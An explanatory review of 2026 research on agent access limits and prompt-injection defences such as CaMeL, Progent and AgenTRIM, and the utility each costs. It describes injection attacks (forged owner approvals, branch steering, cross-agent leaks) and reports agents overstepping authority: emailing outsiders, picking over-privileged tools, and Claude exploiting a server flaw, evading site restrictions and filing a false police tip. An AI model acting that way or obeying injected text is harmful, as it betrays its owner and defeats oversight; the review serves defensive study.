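The tool filter did far worse on a benchmark made up of the tasks that Debenedetti and colleagues had expected to cause trouble. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. A request to pay a bill stored in a file, for instance, does not, because it is clear from the start that the agent needs one tool to read the file and another to send money.

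Shopping tasks often require tools that the user's request gives no sign of needing. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a pair of headphones. The shop requires the agent to log in at checkout, and the login page sends a one-time code by email, so the agent now needs to read the user's mail. A filter that chose the agent's tools at the start has probably removed the email tool, and the purchase fails.

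Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks of this kind, covering shopping, GitHub and daily life. Every task requires the agent to replan and to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as the request to log in. The tasks average 7.1 steps and about three applications, while AgentDojo's average 3.5 steps and between one and two applications. The table shows the effect of the tool filter, with utility measured in runs without an attack.

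| Model | Utility without filter | Utility with filter | Attack success without filter | Attack success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 8.3% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 1.7% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 11.9% | 2.5% |

With GPT-4o, the number of completed tasks fell from 32 to five. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agents could still complete only one task out of 60. The low attack success rates are unimpressive when agents complete so few tasks.

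Defences that fix more in advance did even worse. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a complete program before the agent starts, finished none of the tasks. DRIFT, which can revise its limits during a task, kept utility at 30% with GPT-4o and held attack success to 0.8%. Li and two of his co-authors also helped develop DRIFT, but they count it among the defences that lose too much utility.

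AgentDyn probably overstates how much usefulness is lost in everyday use, because it deliberately includes only tasks that can't be fully planned in advance. The agents also had instructions to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because they kept stopping to ask. A real assistant could tell its owner that it needs to read a login code and wait for permission. It could then complete the purchase, though it would have interrupted the owner.

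The models are also old by now. A stronger model might predict that a purchase could require a login code and keep the email tool from the start. But each such precaution restores some of the access that the filter was supposed to remove. The agent could then read private mail during every purchase, even when it didn't need to.

Most people's work presumably falls between AgentDojo, where 6% of tasks need replanning, and AgentDyn, where all of them do. The tool filter reduces usefulness only slightly when few tasks need replanning, but it is close to unusable when all of them do.

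### LivePI

Other studies found that strong protection interrupted very little ordinary work. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, in May 2026. The agent had working email, chat and web access, files and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance, all on accounts the researchers controlled. They tried 169 attacks with each of five models, and between 10.7% and 29.6% succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks through group chats always worked, apparently in part because OpenClaw passed other people's chat messages to the model with the same label as the user's messages.

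Zhao and colleagues built a defence with two layers. The first screens incoming text for suspicious phrases before the model reads it. The second checks each tool call against fixed rules and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The outcome depends on the tool, its arguments and what happened earlier in the session.

The defence reduced attack success from 27.2% to zero on GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model it was tested with. Calls that the software held for review were counted as stopped, which assumes that the reviewer would have refused them.

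To measure how much the defence interfered with ordinary work, the researchers ran 123 tasks from PinchBench, a separate set of office, research and coding jobs for OpenClaw. The agent made 899 tool calls. The defence held eight of them for review and blocked one, so it interrupted 1% of calls. These interruptions affected at most nine tasks, or about 7%.

The paper describes this as preserving benign utility, but the figures it reports count interruptions, not completed tasks. An interrupted task can still succeed, since a reviewer may approve the call. But counting interrupted calls wouldn't show whether screening incoming text made any answers worse.

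### The policy-enforcement study

Aljumaily and colleagues, whose monitors greatly reduced successful attacks on two small models, also measured how many legitimate tasks the agents completed. In a simulation without attacks, the agents completed between 93.3% and 100% of these tasks under every defence tested. The researchers then repeated part of the experiment with the two real models, using 78 legitimate runs for each combination of model and defence.

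| Limit | Simulation | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 99% |
| List of permitted tools | 98% | 78% | 99% |
| Simple argument checks | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Hardened argument checks | 98% | 68% | 95% |
| Limits tied to the task | 98% | 71% | 99% |
| Limits tied to the task, plus screening by the model | 93% | 44% | 100% |

In the simulation, usefulness was lowest with text marking and a model-based detector added to the strictest monitor. Access limits alone reduced usefulness by at most four percentage points, and the strictest of them reduced it by only two.

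The smaller model completed more tasks with limits than without. It took an unauthorised action in 40% of its unrestricted runs, with no attacker involved, and the monitors stopped most or all of these mistakes. A restriction can therefore make an error-prone agent more useful. The larger model made no such mistakes, and the limits tied to the task made no measurable difference to how many tasks it completed. With so few runs, the true effect for that model could be a loss or a gain of up to about six points.

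The simulated figures are weaker evidence. The researchers chose the rate of legitimate actions that no fixed policy had anticipated (5%), so the small loss partly reflects their own assumption. The simulation can't show how often a real company's policy would overlook something its staff need.

### Who wrote the rules, and for which tasks

Much of the gap between AgentDyn's results and those of the more encouraging studies comes from how each defence decides what to permit. AgentDojo's tool filter refuses everything that a model didn't list at the start, so an unexpected step can stop the work. The LivePI defence allows every call that doesn't trigger a rule, including unexpected but harmless ones, so it can handle varied tasks with few interruptions. However, it also allows harmful calls that nobody wrote a rule against.

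Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they tailored the defence to the benchmark. They knew which harmful steps to expect and added seven custom rules covering things like wallet keys, firewall settings, email and passwords, which their attacks also targeted. Many of the tools in the ordinary tasks fell outside these rules, and the researchers warn that a workplace with more sensitive resources might get more interruptions. The zero for attacks and the 1% for interruptions therefore come from different kinds of work, and a company whose staff handle payments and confidential files all day would want both figures for the same tasks.

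Aljumaily and colleagues also refuse actions by default, as the tool filter does, but they didn't rely on a model to predict what each task would need. They wrote the 13 tasks themselves, and their strictest policy permits exactly the actions that their scoring counts as authorised. Such a policy will rarely block an action that a task needs. Real administrators have no such list and have to guess what people will ask for.

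Kodathala's *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks every tool call on a separate computer the agent can't control, using rules such as which recipients are permitted. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it stopped all seven calls that served an attacker, but it also stopped a legitimate payment because the user had never paid that recipient before. Stolen payments usually go to new recipients too, so a rule based only on the recipient can't distinguish them from legitimate first payments. A person or further evidence would have to settle those cases.

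### Work that users never attempt

Benchmarks also leave out the tasks that people stop giving to an agent because it lacks the access to do them. Debenedetti and colleagues chose AgentDojo's tools by working out what its tasks required, so every task is possible before a defence removes any tools. The owner of a real agent may never have connected it to a calendar, in which case nobody asks it to arrange a meeting and there is no failure to log.

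The usual formula for utility can overstate how useful a restricted agent is, because it leaves out jobs the owner has stopped requesting. Suppose the owner of an email assistant has 100 jobs for it each month, and 30 of them involve sending a message. The owner removes the sending tool and soon stops asking for those 30. If the assistant completes 69 of the remaining 70, its utility by the usual formula is 98.6%, but it has completed only 69% of the jobs the owner originally wanted done.

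The assistant can still help with the 31 missing jobs by drafting messages for the owner to send. This takes the owner a few minutes per message, which matters little for a monthly report but a great deal for a company that answers thousands of customers. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of least privilege should measure wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users, as well as prevented attacks, and note that researchers have no agreed way to do this.

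None of the experiments above followed real users before and after a restriction. OpenAI could get closer to an answer by comparing what people ask ChatGPT to do in the weeks before and after they turn on Lockdown Mode. It would still learn little about everyone else, because the people who choose such a setting are probably those who expect to miss the least.

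## What can still go wrong inside the access that remains?

An agent needs some permitted actions to be useful, and any of them can do harm in the wrong circumstances. For example, an owner may let an email assistant mark messages as read so that it can clear away newsletters. An attacker can then get it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, and the owner misses the deadline. The two tool calls differ only in which message they name, so a monitor outside the model would allow both. The developer could write a narrower rule, perhaps one that protects messages from colleagues, but that would also stop the assistant from clearing away their out-of-date reminders. Whether the action is helpful or harmful depends on whether the owner would want it, and the tool call doesn't contain that information.

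Two failures described earlier happened because the system could not distinguish harmful actions from legitimate ones. This was true of false and true status reports in Aljumaily and colleagues' strictest monitor, and of thefts and honest first payments in Kodathala's system.

### When a genuine request and a fake look the same

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (May 2026) argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate work. They reject the usual view of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data. In one of their examples, an email with no hidden command asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should grant the refund only if the head really approved it, but a defence that made the agent ignore such statements would also make it ignore genuine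 approvals.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build their argument on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and under what conditions it may be shared. They ask the same five questions about an agent's actions. An attacker succeeds by supplying a false answer to one of them, such as an invented approval, that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

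Suppose the owner lets the email assistant pay travel claims that the head of department has approved. An email arrives from the account of Maria, a colleague, asking for a $400 refund and saying that the head has approved it. Maria may have sent it after getting approval, or an attacker who has taken over her account may have sent exactly the same email without approval. The assistant can't see the head's approvals, so it has the same information in both cases.

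Let *p* be the probability that the assistant pays when it has this information. A strict rule makes *p* either 0 or 1, while a model whose output varies may have a value in between. But *p* has to be the same in both cases, because nothing the assistant can observe tells them apart. So:

- chance of paying the fake claim = *p*
- chance of refusing the genuine claim = 1 − *p*
- sum of the two errors = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

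At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more. An assistant that pays 10% of the time pays 10% of the fake claims and refuses 90% of the genuine ones. One that always pays or never pays gets every claim of one kind wrong.

The share of emails that the assistant handles wrongly differs from the sum because it depends on how common the fakes are. If one claim in 100 is fake, an assistant that always pays is wrong 1% of the time, and one that never pays is wrong 99% of the time. Always paying may still be the worse policy, because attackers who learn of it will send more fakes, and a wrong payment may cost much more than a wrong refusal.

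A more capable model would face the same trade-off, and so would a separate monitor with only the same information. Removing the payment tool sets *p* to zero, which blocks payment of genuine claims as well as fake ones.

### What the proof assumes

The proof is short and hard to dispute, so the argument depends on how often its assumptions hold. All the information the assistant has when it decides must be identical in the two cases, including past conversations, memory, tool results and the outcome of any checks. If Maria's real emails always came with a receipt and the fake had none, the proof would not apply. The attacker must also be able to create the fake case by changing only what he controls, without contradicting anything the assistant has verified. Finally, the proof takes as given which action is right in each case, although people in the same office may disagree about what an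 assistant should do unasked.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they have not proved such pairs of cases exist in every deployment, but they expect these pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision. They also write that a fully autonomous agent will "always face a tradeoff". Their proof does not support a claim that strong, because an agent with a narrow job might be able to check every fact relevant to that job.

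### What extra verification changes

If the assistant can look up the head's approvals in the finance system, it finds a record in the genuine case and none in the attack, so it can tell the two apart and get both right. A cryptographic signature or a question to the owner can distinguish other genuine cases from attacks that look the same. These checks can help even if the model is no harder to fool, provided the attacker can't forge the answer.

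However, each check covers only some claims. A signature can prove that an email came from Maria's account, but not that Maria sent it or that what it says is true. The approval record can confirm the $400 claim, but if the email also says that Maria has changed banks, the assistant needs another way to check the new account. Some claims have no record to check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that asks the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday. A quick confirmation serves the owner well if this is true, but an attacker could make the same claim falsely to convince the assistant that confirming is in the owner's interests.

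The proof extends to any set of checks a developer might choose. If every available set leaves at least one indistinguishable pair, no policy can avoid the trade-off. Whether every set does leave such a pair depends on the particular deployment. Asking the owner resolves many cases, but the agent then no longer works alone, and the owner may not know the answer either.

Verification and access limits work well together. An assistant that can only pay approved claims to bank accounts already on file has far fewer statements to judge than one that can send money anywhere, so its developer has a realistic chance of checking them all.

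### How models judge claims of permission

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how models handle such claims. They gave an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a request that did not authorise it to send anything, such as summarising the inbox. A second model wrote emails meant to make sending seem appropriate, and revised them after each failure. The assistant eventually sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. The most common successful approach was to fake an earlier message from the owner, which the assistant treated as the owner's permission. The best of these emails also worked without further changes 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

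The experiment favoured the attacker, which knew the assistant's standing instructions and could make up to 15 attempts in each of three separate runs. Those instructions told the assistant to send when appropriate without asking the owner first. There were also ways to tell these cases apart. A filter that chose tools from the owner's request would have withheld the sending tool, and an assistant that could search the owner's sent mail might have found that the quoted message did not exist. The experiment is therefore better evidence of poor judgement in 2026 models than of a limit that no agent could overcome.

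Detectors did little or no better than guessing. The researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other only said that an automated reply would be fine. Meta's Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Such detectors look for wording typical of known attacks, which neither version contained. A developer could train one to flag claims of permission, but it would flag true ones too.

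Agents also exceeded their authority when nobody was trying to deceive them. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do an internal job it was authorized to do, such as updating a tracker, and to send an outside contact a message the owner had not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contacted the outsider in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the owner added one sentence saying that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. A software limit on recipients would have blocked GPT-5.2's remaining unapproved messages.

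### Tools more powerful than the task needs

An agent may also choose a tool with more authority than it needs when a less powerful one would do the job. This increases the harm if an attacker has hijacked the agent or if the agent has made a mistake. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a benchmark for this behavior. It has 544 scenarios, each with three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. It can use the ordinary personnel system, which validates the change and notifies people, or write directly to the database and bypass those safeguards.

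The agent gets up to five turns. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, while the powerful tools work the first time. The benchmark counts a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried every standard one.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Errors had a strong effect. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only five scenarios, but turned to one after trying one standard tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. The benchmark guarantees these errors, so its rates describe agents under difficult conditions rather than in ordinary use.

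Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. It cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because a request to change an employee's manager isn't harmful, and learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach a model to carry out legitimate ones with less authority. Training aimed at over-privileged choices worked better. After Yang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for finishing tasks with standard tools, its rate of such choices fell to 27.0%, with little change in its general abilities.

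Newer models also often choose more authority than a task requires. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested ten models on requests involving email, online shopping and files. The models had to choose one of 20 skills for each request. They failed between 35.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 52.7% (GPT-5.4) of the time, mostly by choosing a skill with more authority than necessary. In a separate test, the models received a skill and had to choose tools for it, and they failed between 45.2% and 66.6% of the time. The tool figures probably exaggerate the danger, because the scoring counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privileged, even a harmless one.

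### Labels and instructions

The models in these tests had to infer each tool's authority from its ordinary description. In October, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether stating that authority helps, in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models. Their labels gave each tool's type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tested an instruction to use the least authority necessary and to retry at the same level after an error. Both measures left every tool available to the agent.

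The table shows how often the agents completed the task without using a powerful tool at all, which the researchers call safe completion.

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
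| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Qwen3.5-397B had the largest gain in the study, from 18.8% to 51.1% with both measures, though GPT-5.2 reached a higher rate, 68.9%, with the instruction alone. Even with both measures, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios.

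Labels alone cut Qwen3.5-397B's over-privileged choices, the benchmark's own measure, from 38.4% to 19.1%, but its safe completion rose by less than three percentage points. Parkinson and colleagues explain the difference with a task to publish an article. Without labels or the instruction, the model tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels alone, it tried all three standard tools, got three errors and then used the same powerful tool, which the benchmark by then no longer counted as over-privileged. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, which worked. Labels therefore mostly delayed the use of powerful tools, while the instruction told the model what to do instead.

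A model can also have a low rate of safe completion because it is cautious. In most scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. The benchmark counts this as a failure to complete the task, but an owner worried about the database might prefer it.

The researchers recommend labels as an easy addition to enforced limits, not a replacement for them. Because labels are text in the model's context, they have to come from a source an attacker can't alter. If the ordinary personnel system is enough for the work, it is safer not to connect the database tool at all.

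### Workarounds without an attacker

An agent that loses access to one tool can sometimes get the same result with the others. The agent in Anthropic's calendar example has no access to email but can still pass on a message through an invitation. In another of the company's examples, an agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. It has permission to read every document it uses. Anthropic traces both cases to agents' ability to find routes that the user did not spell out, which is also what makes them useful. An administrator who wants to keep salaries private therefore has to consider everything the agent can read, not just the system where the salaries are stored.

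Anthropic has since seen its models work around limits on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, reached data that a site had restricted with a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for opening web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

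The best-known case involved no hijacking. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October. A rule that let the model read pages but not submit forms would have prevented this.

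Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Agents in ToolPrivBench did something similar when they switched to a more powerful tool after an error. The workarounds on real sites are more serious because some got past the restriction itself. For example, running commands through a software flaw goes beyond any access the site's owner meant to give.

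Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company had also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The restriction will last until Anthropic can be sure of controlling its agents, according to *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026). The cut protects other people's websites from the tests, but presumably makes it harder for Anthropic to find out how Claude behaves on live sites before customers use it there.

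## Can access be granted only when a task needs it?

A fixed limit has to suit every task an agent might get. If the email assistant can never write to strangers, it can't answer a new customer, but if it always can, a hijacked assistant can send private mail to an attacker. The limit could instead change with the task. Software could work out a policy from the owner's request, or the agent could be required to ask a person before taking a sensitive action.

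### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") decides an agent's steps before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parts fit together. Suppose the owner of the email assistant asks it to find the date of the budget meeting and send it to Maria.

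1. A planning model receives the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no mail. It writes a short program that searches the inbox for the meeting, extracts the date and sends it to Maria.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the search tool and stores the messages as a value in the program. The planning model never receives them.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, extracts the date from the messages. It has no tools and can only hand a value back to the program.
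4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Anything the program computes from the date inherits the date's record.
5. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy on the tool, its arguments and their records. The policy allows or refuses the call.

A hostile message in the inbox can still trick the quarantined model into returning a false date. But it can't make the assistant forward the inbox, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. The policy guards against false values in legitimate calls. For instance, if the program had to look up Maria's address in an email, an attacker might have planted a different address, and a policy could block sending anything to an address from an untrusted message.

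CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Aljumaily and colleagues. CaMeL's main security result is a guarantee that, if the interpreter works correctly, no text the agent reads can add a step to the plan. This is stronger than a low attack success rate because it doesn't depend on which attacks the testers tried.

Usefulness can fall much further than those seven percentage points. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and its policies on the same 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and no attacks, and the system completed 49. In 22 cases the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and in at least 17 more a policy blocked it. One of their example rules refuses any payment whose recipient or amount came from an untrusted source. This stops an attacker who plants a false account number, but also prevents the owner from paying a genuine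 bill that arrived by email.

CaMeL also can't follow instructions that the agent hasn't read when the planning model writes the program. If the owner says "do what Maria asks in her email", the planning model can't include Maria's requests in the program. This helps explain why CaMeL finished none of AgentDyn's tasks.

Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time, so they are poorly suited to a rule such as "resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing". CaMeLoT works out the paths a program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the problem to the planning model, which tries again. In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL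 can't easily express. Checking in advance saves the time and expense of running a plan that would later be refused, but the agent can complete a blocked task only if the planning model finds another plan that the rules allow.

### CaMeL on a computer screen

An agent that operates a computer normally looks at each new screen before it decides where to click. CaMeL does not allow its planning model to see these screens, so Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write out in advance what to do in every situation it might meet. The resulting program has a quarantined model describe the screen, checks the description against an expected condition, such as whether a login page is open, and then follows one of several prepared branches. These programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo's tasks.

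The researchers tested this design on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic tasks in browsers, office software and other desktop programs. They report that it retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5, of which the restricted agent completed 62 at least once in five attempts. On a single attempt it completed 31, or 28%. Achieving the higher figure in practice requires someone to pick out the successful attempt, and on a live account a failed attempt may already have changed something. The restricted agent also used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unrestricted one.

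An attacker still can't add steps but can influence which prepared branch the agent follows, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, many plans include a step for dismissing cookie notices, so an advert that imitates one can lead the agent to the attacker's website. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because a click at a given position has no fixed meaning. The researchers tried checking the quarantined model's answers against the page's underlying code and against other models' readings of the screen. Neither check stopped every attack, and the one with extra models raised token use to 6.57 times that of an unrestricted agent.

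### CaMeL with several agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them runs CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a database agent, a notification agent and a coordinator. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the database contained an entry written by an attacker. The entry didn't change the database agent's or the coordinator's plan. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction. The notification agent's planning model therefore read the attacker's text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

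The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends to another into an instruction and a set of data values. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction, and the interpreter prevents the sending agent from putting any tool's output into the instruction.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran ordinary CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. Results varied widely between models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the benchmark.

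On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's security policies, so a company that also needs rules about data would presumably see a larger drop.

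CaMeL seems to reduce utility less as planning models improve, but the strongest models also resist most ready-made attacks without it. An owner who uses CaMeL with one of these models gives up about 14 points of utility, mainly for protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet. That may be worthwhile for an agent that handles payments, but probably not for one that sorts newsletters.

### AgenTRIM: fewer tools at each step

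AgenTRIM lets the agent keep choosing its next step from what it has read, and narrows its tools as it goes. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, first sort the tools into two groups. Tools that only read count as low-risk, and tools that change something count as high-risk. At each step, the agent proposes the calls it wants to make:

- If they are all low-risk, it keeps access to every low-risk tool.
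- If they are all high-risk, it gets only the tools it named.
- If it proposes a mixture, the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.

A separate model then judges each high-risk call against a short summary of the task's progress, without seeing the agent's reasoning.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AgenTRIM reduced attack success from 24.3% to 2.3% and raised the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 71.1% to 77.1%. Most of that rise probably comes from the progress summary, not the restriction. The undefended agent often got stuck calling the same tool repeatedly, and completion dropped significantly when the researchers removed the summary. Repeating the user's request after every tool call, with no limit on access, raised completion to 78.5%. With GPT-4o mini, AgenTRIM completed slightly fewer tasks than the undefended agent. It also took about 1.8 times as long and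 cost about twice as much.

Most of the attacks that still succeeded made the agent visit a particular web page. AgenTRIM treated fetching a page as low-risk reading, and this attack worked about half the time in the 21 tasks where it appeared. The label was too lenient, because an agent can leak private data in the address of a page it requests. Betser and colleagues note that an organisation can relabel such tools. In their tests, attack success rose sharply when they labelled every tool low-risk, and the agent completed far fewer tasks when they labelled every tool high-risk.

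AgenTRIM offers no guarantee like CaMeL's. The judging model relies on a summary that another model writes after reading the tools' results, so hostile text in those results could in principle influence the judgement. The tests used AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, so they don't show what an attacker could do by adapting to the defence.

### Progent: written rules that can change

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls an agent with written rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as allowing Slack messages to only one named person. Software checks every call against the rules and blocks any that no rule allows. The agent receives an explanation of the refusal, so it can look for another way to finish the task.

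A model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside content. The model can propose changes later, as the agent learns more. Let *A* be the set of calls that the current rules allow, and *A′* the set that the proposed rules would allow. A logic solver, a program that settles such questions by proof, checks whether:

*A′* ⊆ *A*

If every call in *A′* is already in *A*, the change gives the agent no new access and takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's access can therefore shrink but not grow, even if hostile text has manipulated the model that writes the rules.

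In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list includes summarising recent mail and posting the summary to the user's Slack, so the agent needs more tools, which somebody has to approve. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules let it post only to that user. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but the agent can't send email without another approval. CaMeL would have trouble with this task because the necessary steps are in Alice's email.

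With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent. For these tests, the researchers set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, as a careless user might, so the low rates don't depend on a vigilant user. The initial rules alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Refusing every expansion was safer than approving them all, and no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion.

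Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, which suggests that Progent would rarely need to interrupt its user on tasks like AgentDojo's. Few of those tasks require an agent to change its plan, and the researchers had allowed non-sensitive reading tools from the start. An agent that does work like AgentDyn's shopping tasks would probably need approval much more often.

| System | Attack success on AgentDojo | Legitimate tasks completed | Who sets the limits |
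|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Attackers can't add steps, by design | 77%, against 84% undefended | A model writes the plan, and people write the policies |
| AgenTRIM | 2.3%, against 24.3% undefended | 77.1%, against 71.1% undefended | A model labels the tools, and another judges high-risk calls |
| Progent | 1.0%, against 39.9% undefended | About the same as undefended | A model writes the rules, and a person can approve expansions |

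The table is not a ranking of the three systems. AgenTRIM and Progent were both tested with GPT-4o, but attacks succeeded at very different rates against their undefended agents, so the test conditions must have differed. Betser and colleagues took most of their figures for rival systems from other papers, and they warn that differences in models and versions can bias such comparisons.

### When the policy is wrong

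According to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), a mistake in a policy can either break a legitimate function or create a vulnerability. People notice the broken function much sooner. An employee who is blocked from paying a supplier complains the same day, but if a rule allows payments to anyone, nobody has a reason to complain until money goes missing. Policies will therefore tend to become broader over time unless somebody regularly looks for permissions that no task needs.

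Policies written by hand are limited by their writers' foresight. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this objection to Progent, and adds that hostile text in a tool's result might cause an update that loosens the rules. The solver's check addresses the second problem if a person or a fixed rule decides whether to allow each expansion of access, but not if the system approves every expansion.

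Policies written by a model can fail because the model lacks local knowledge. Most of the attacks that got past Progent on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. When the researchers wrote that knowledge into rules by hand, no attack succeeded. Progent also lets an organisation set permanent rules that task-specific rules can't override. An administrator can record the company's approved suppliers once, and the model then only has to work out what each request needs.

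The request itself may not be clear enough to turn into rules. Surapani and colleagues discuss PAuth, a system that derives permissions from parts of a request in ordinary language, and point out that how to divide the request can be ambiguous. A request to send Maria the meeting date specifies the recipient and the content, but "look after my email while I'm away" specifies almost nothing, so any policy that lets the assistant do the job will be broad.

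### What human approval restores, and what it costs

With an approval step, a system can allow actions that a fixed rule would have to forbid, such as reading a login code or paying a new recipient. The person who reviews the request may also know something the agent cannot observe, such as whether the head of department really approved a refund.

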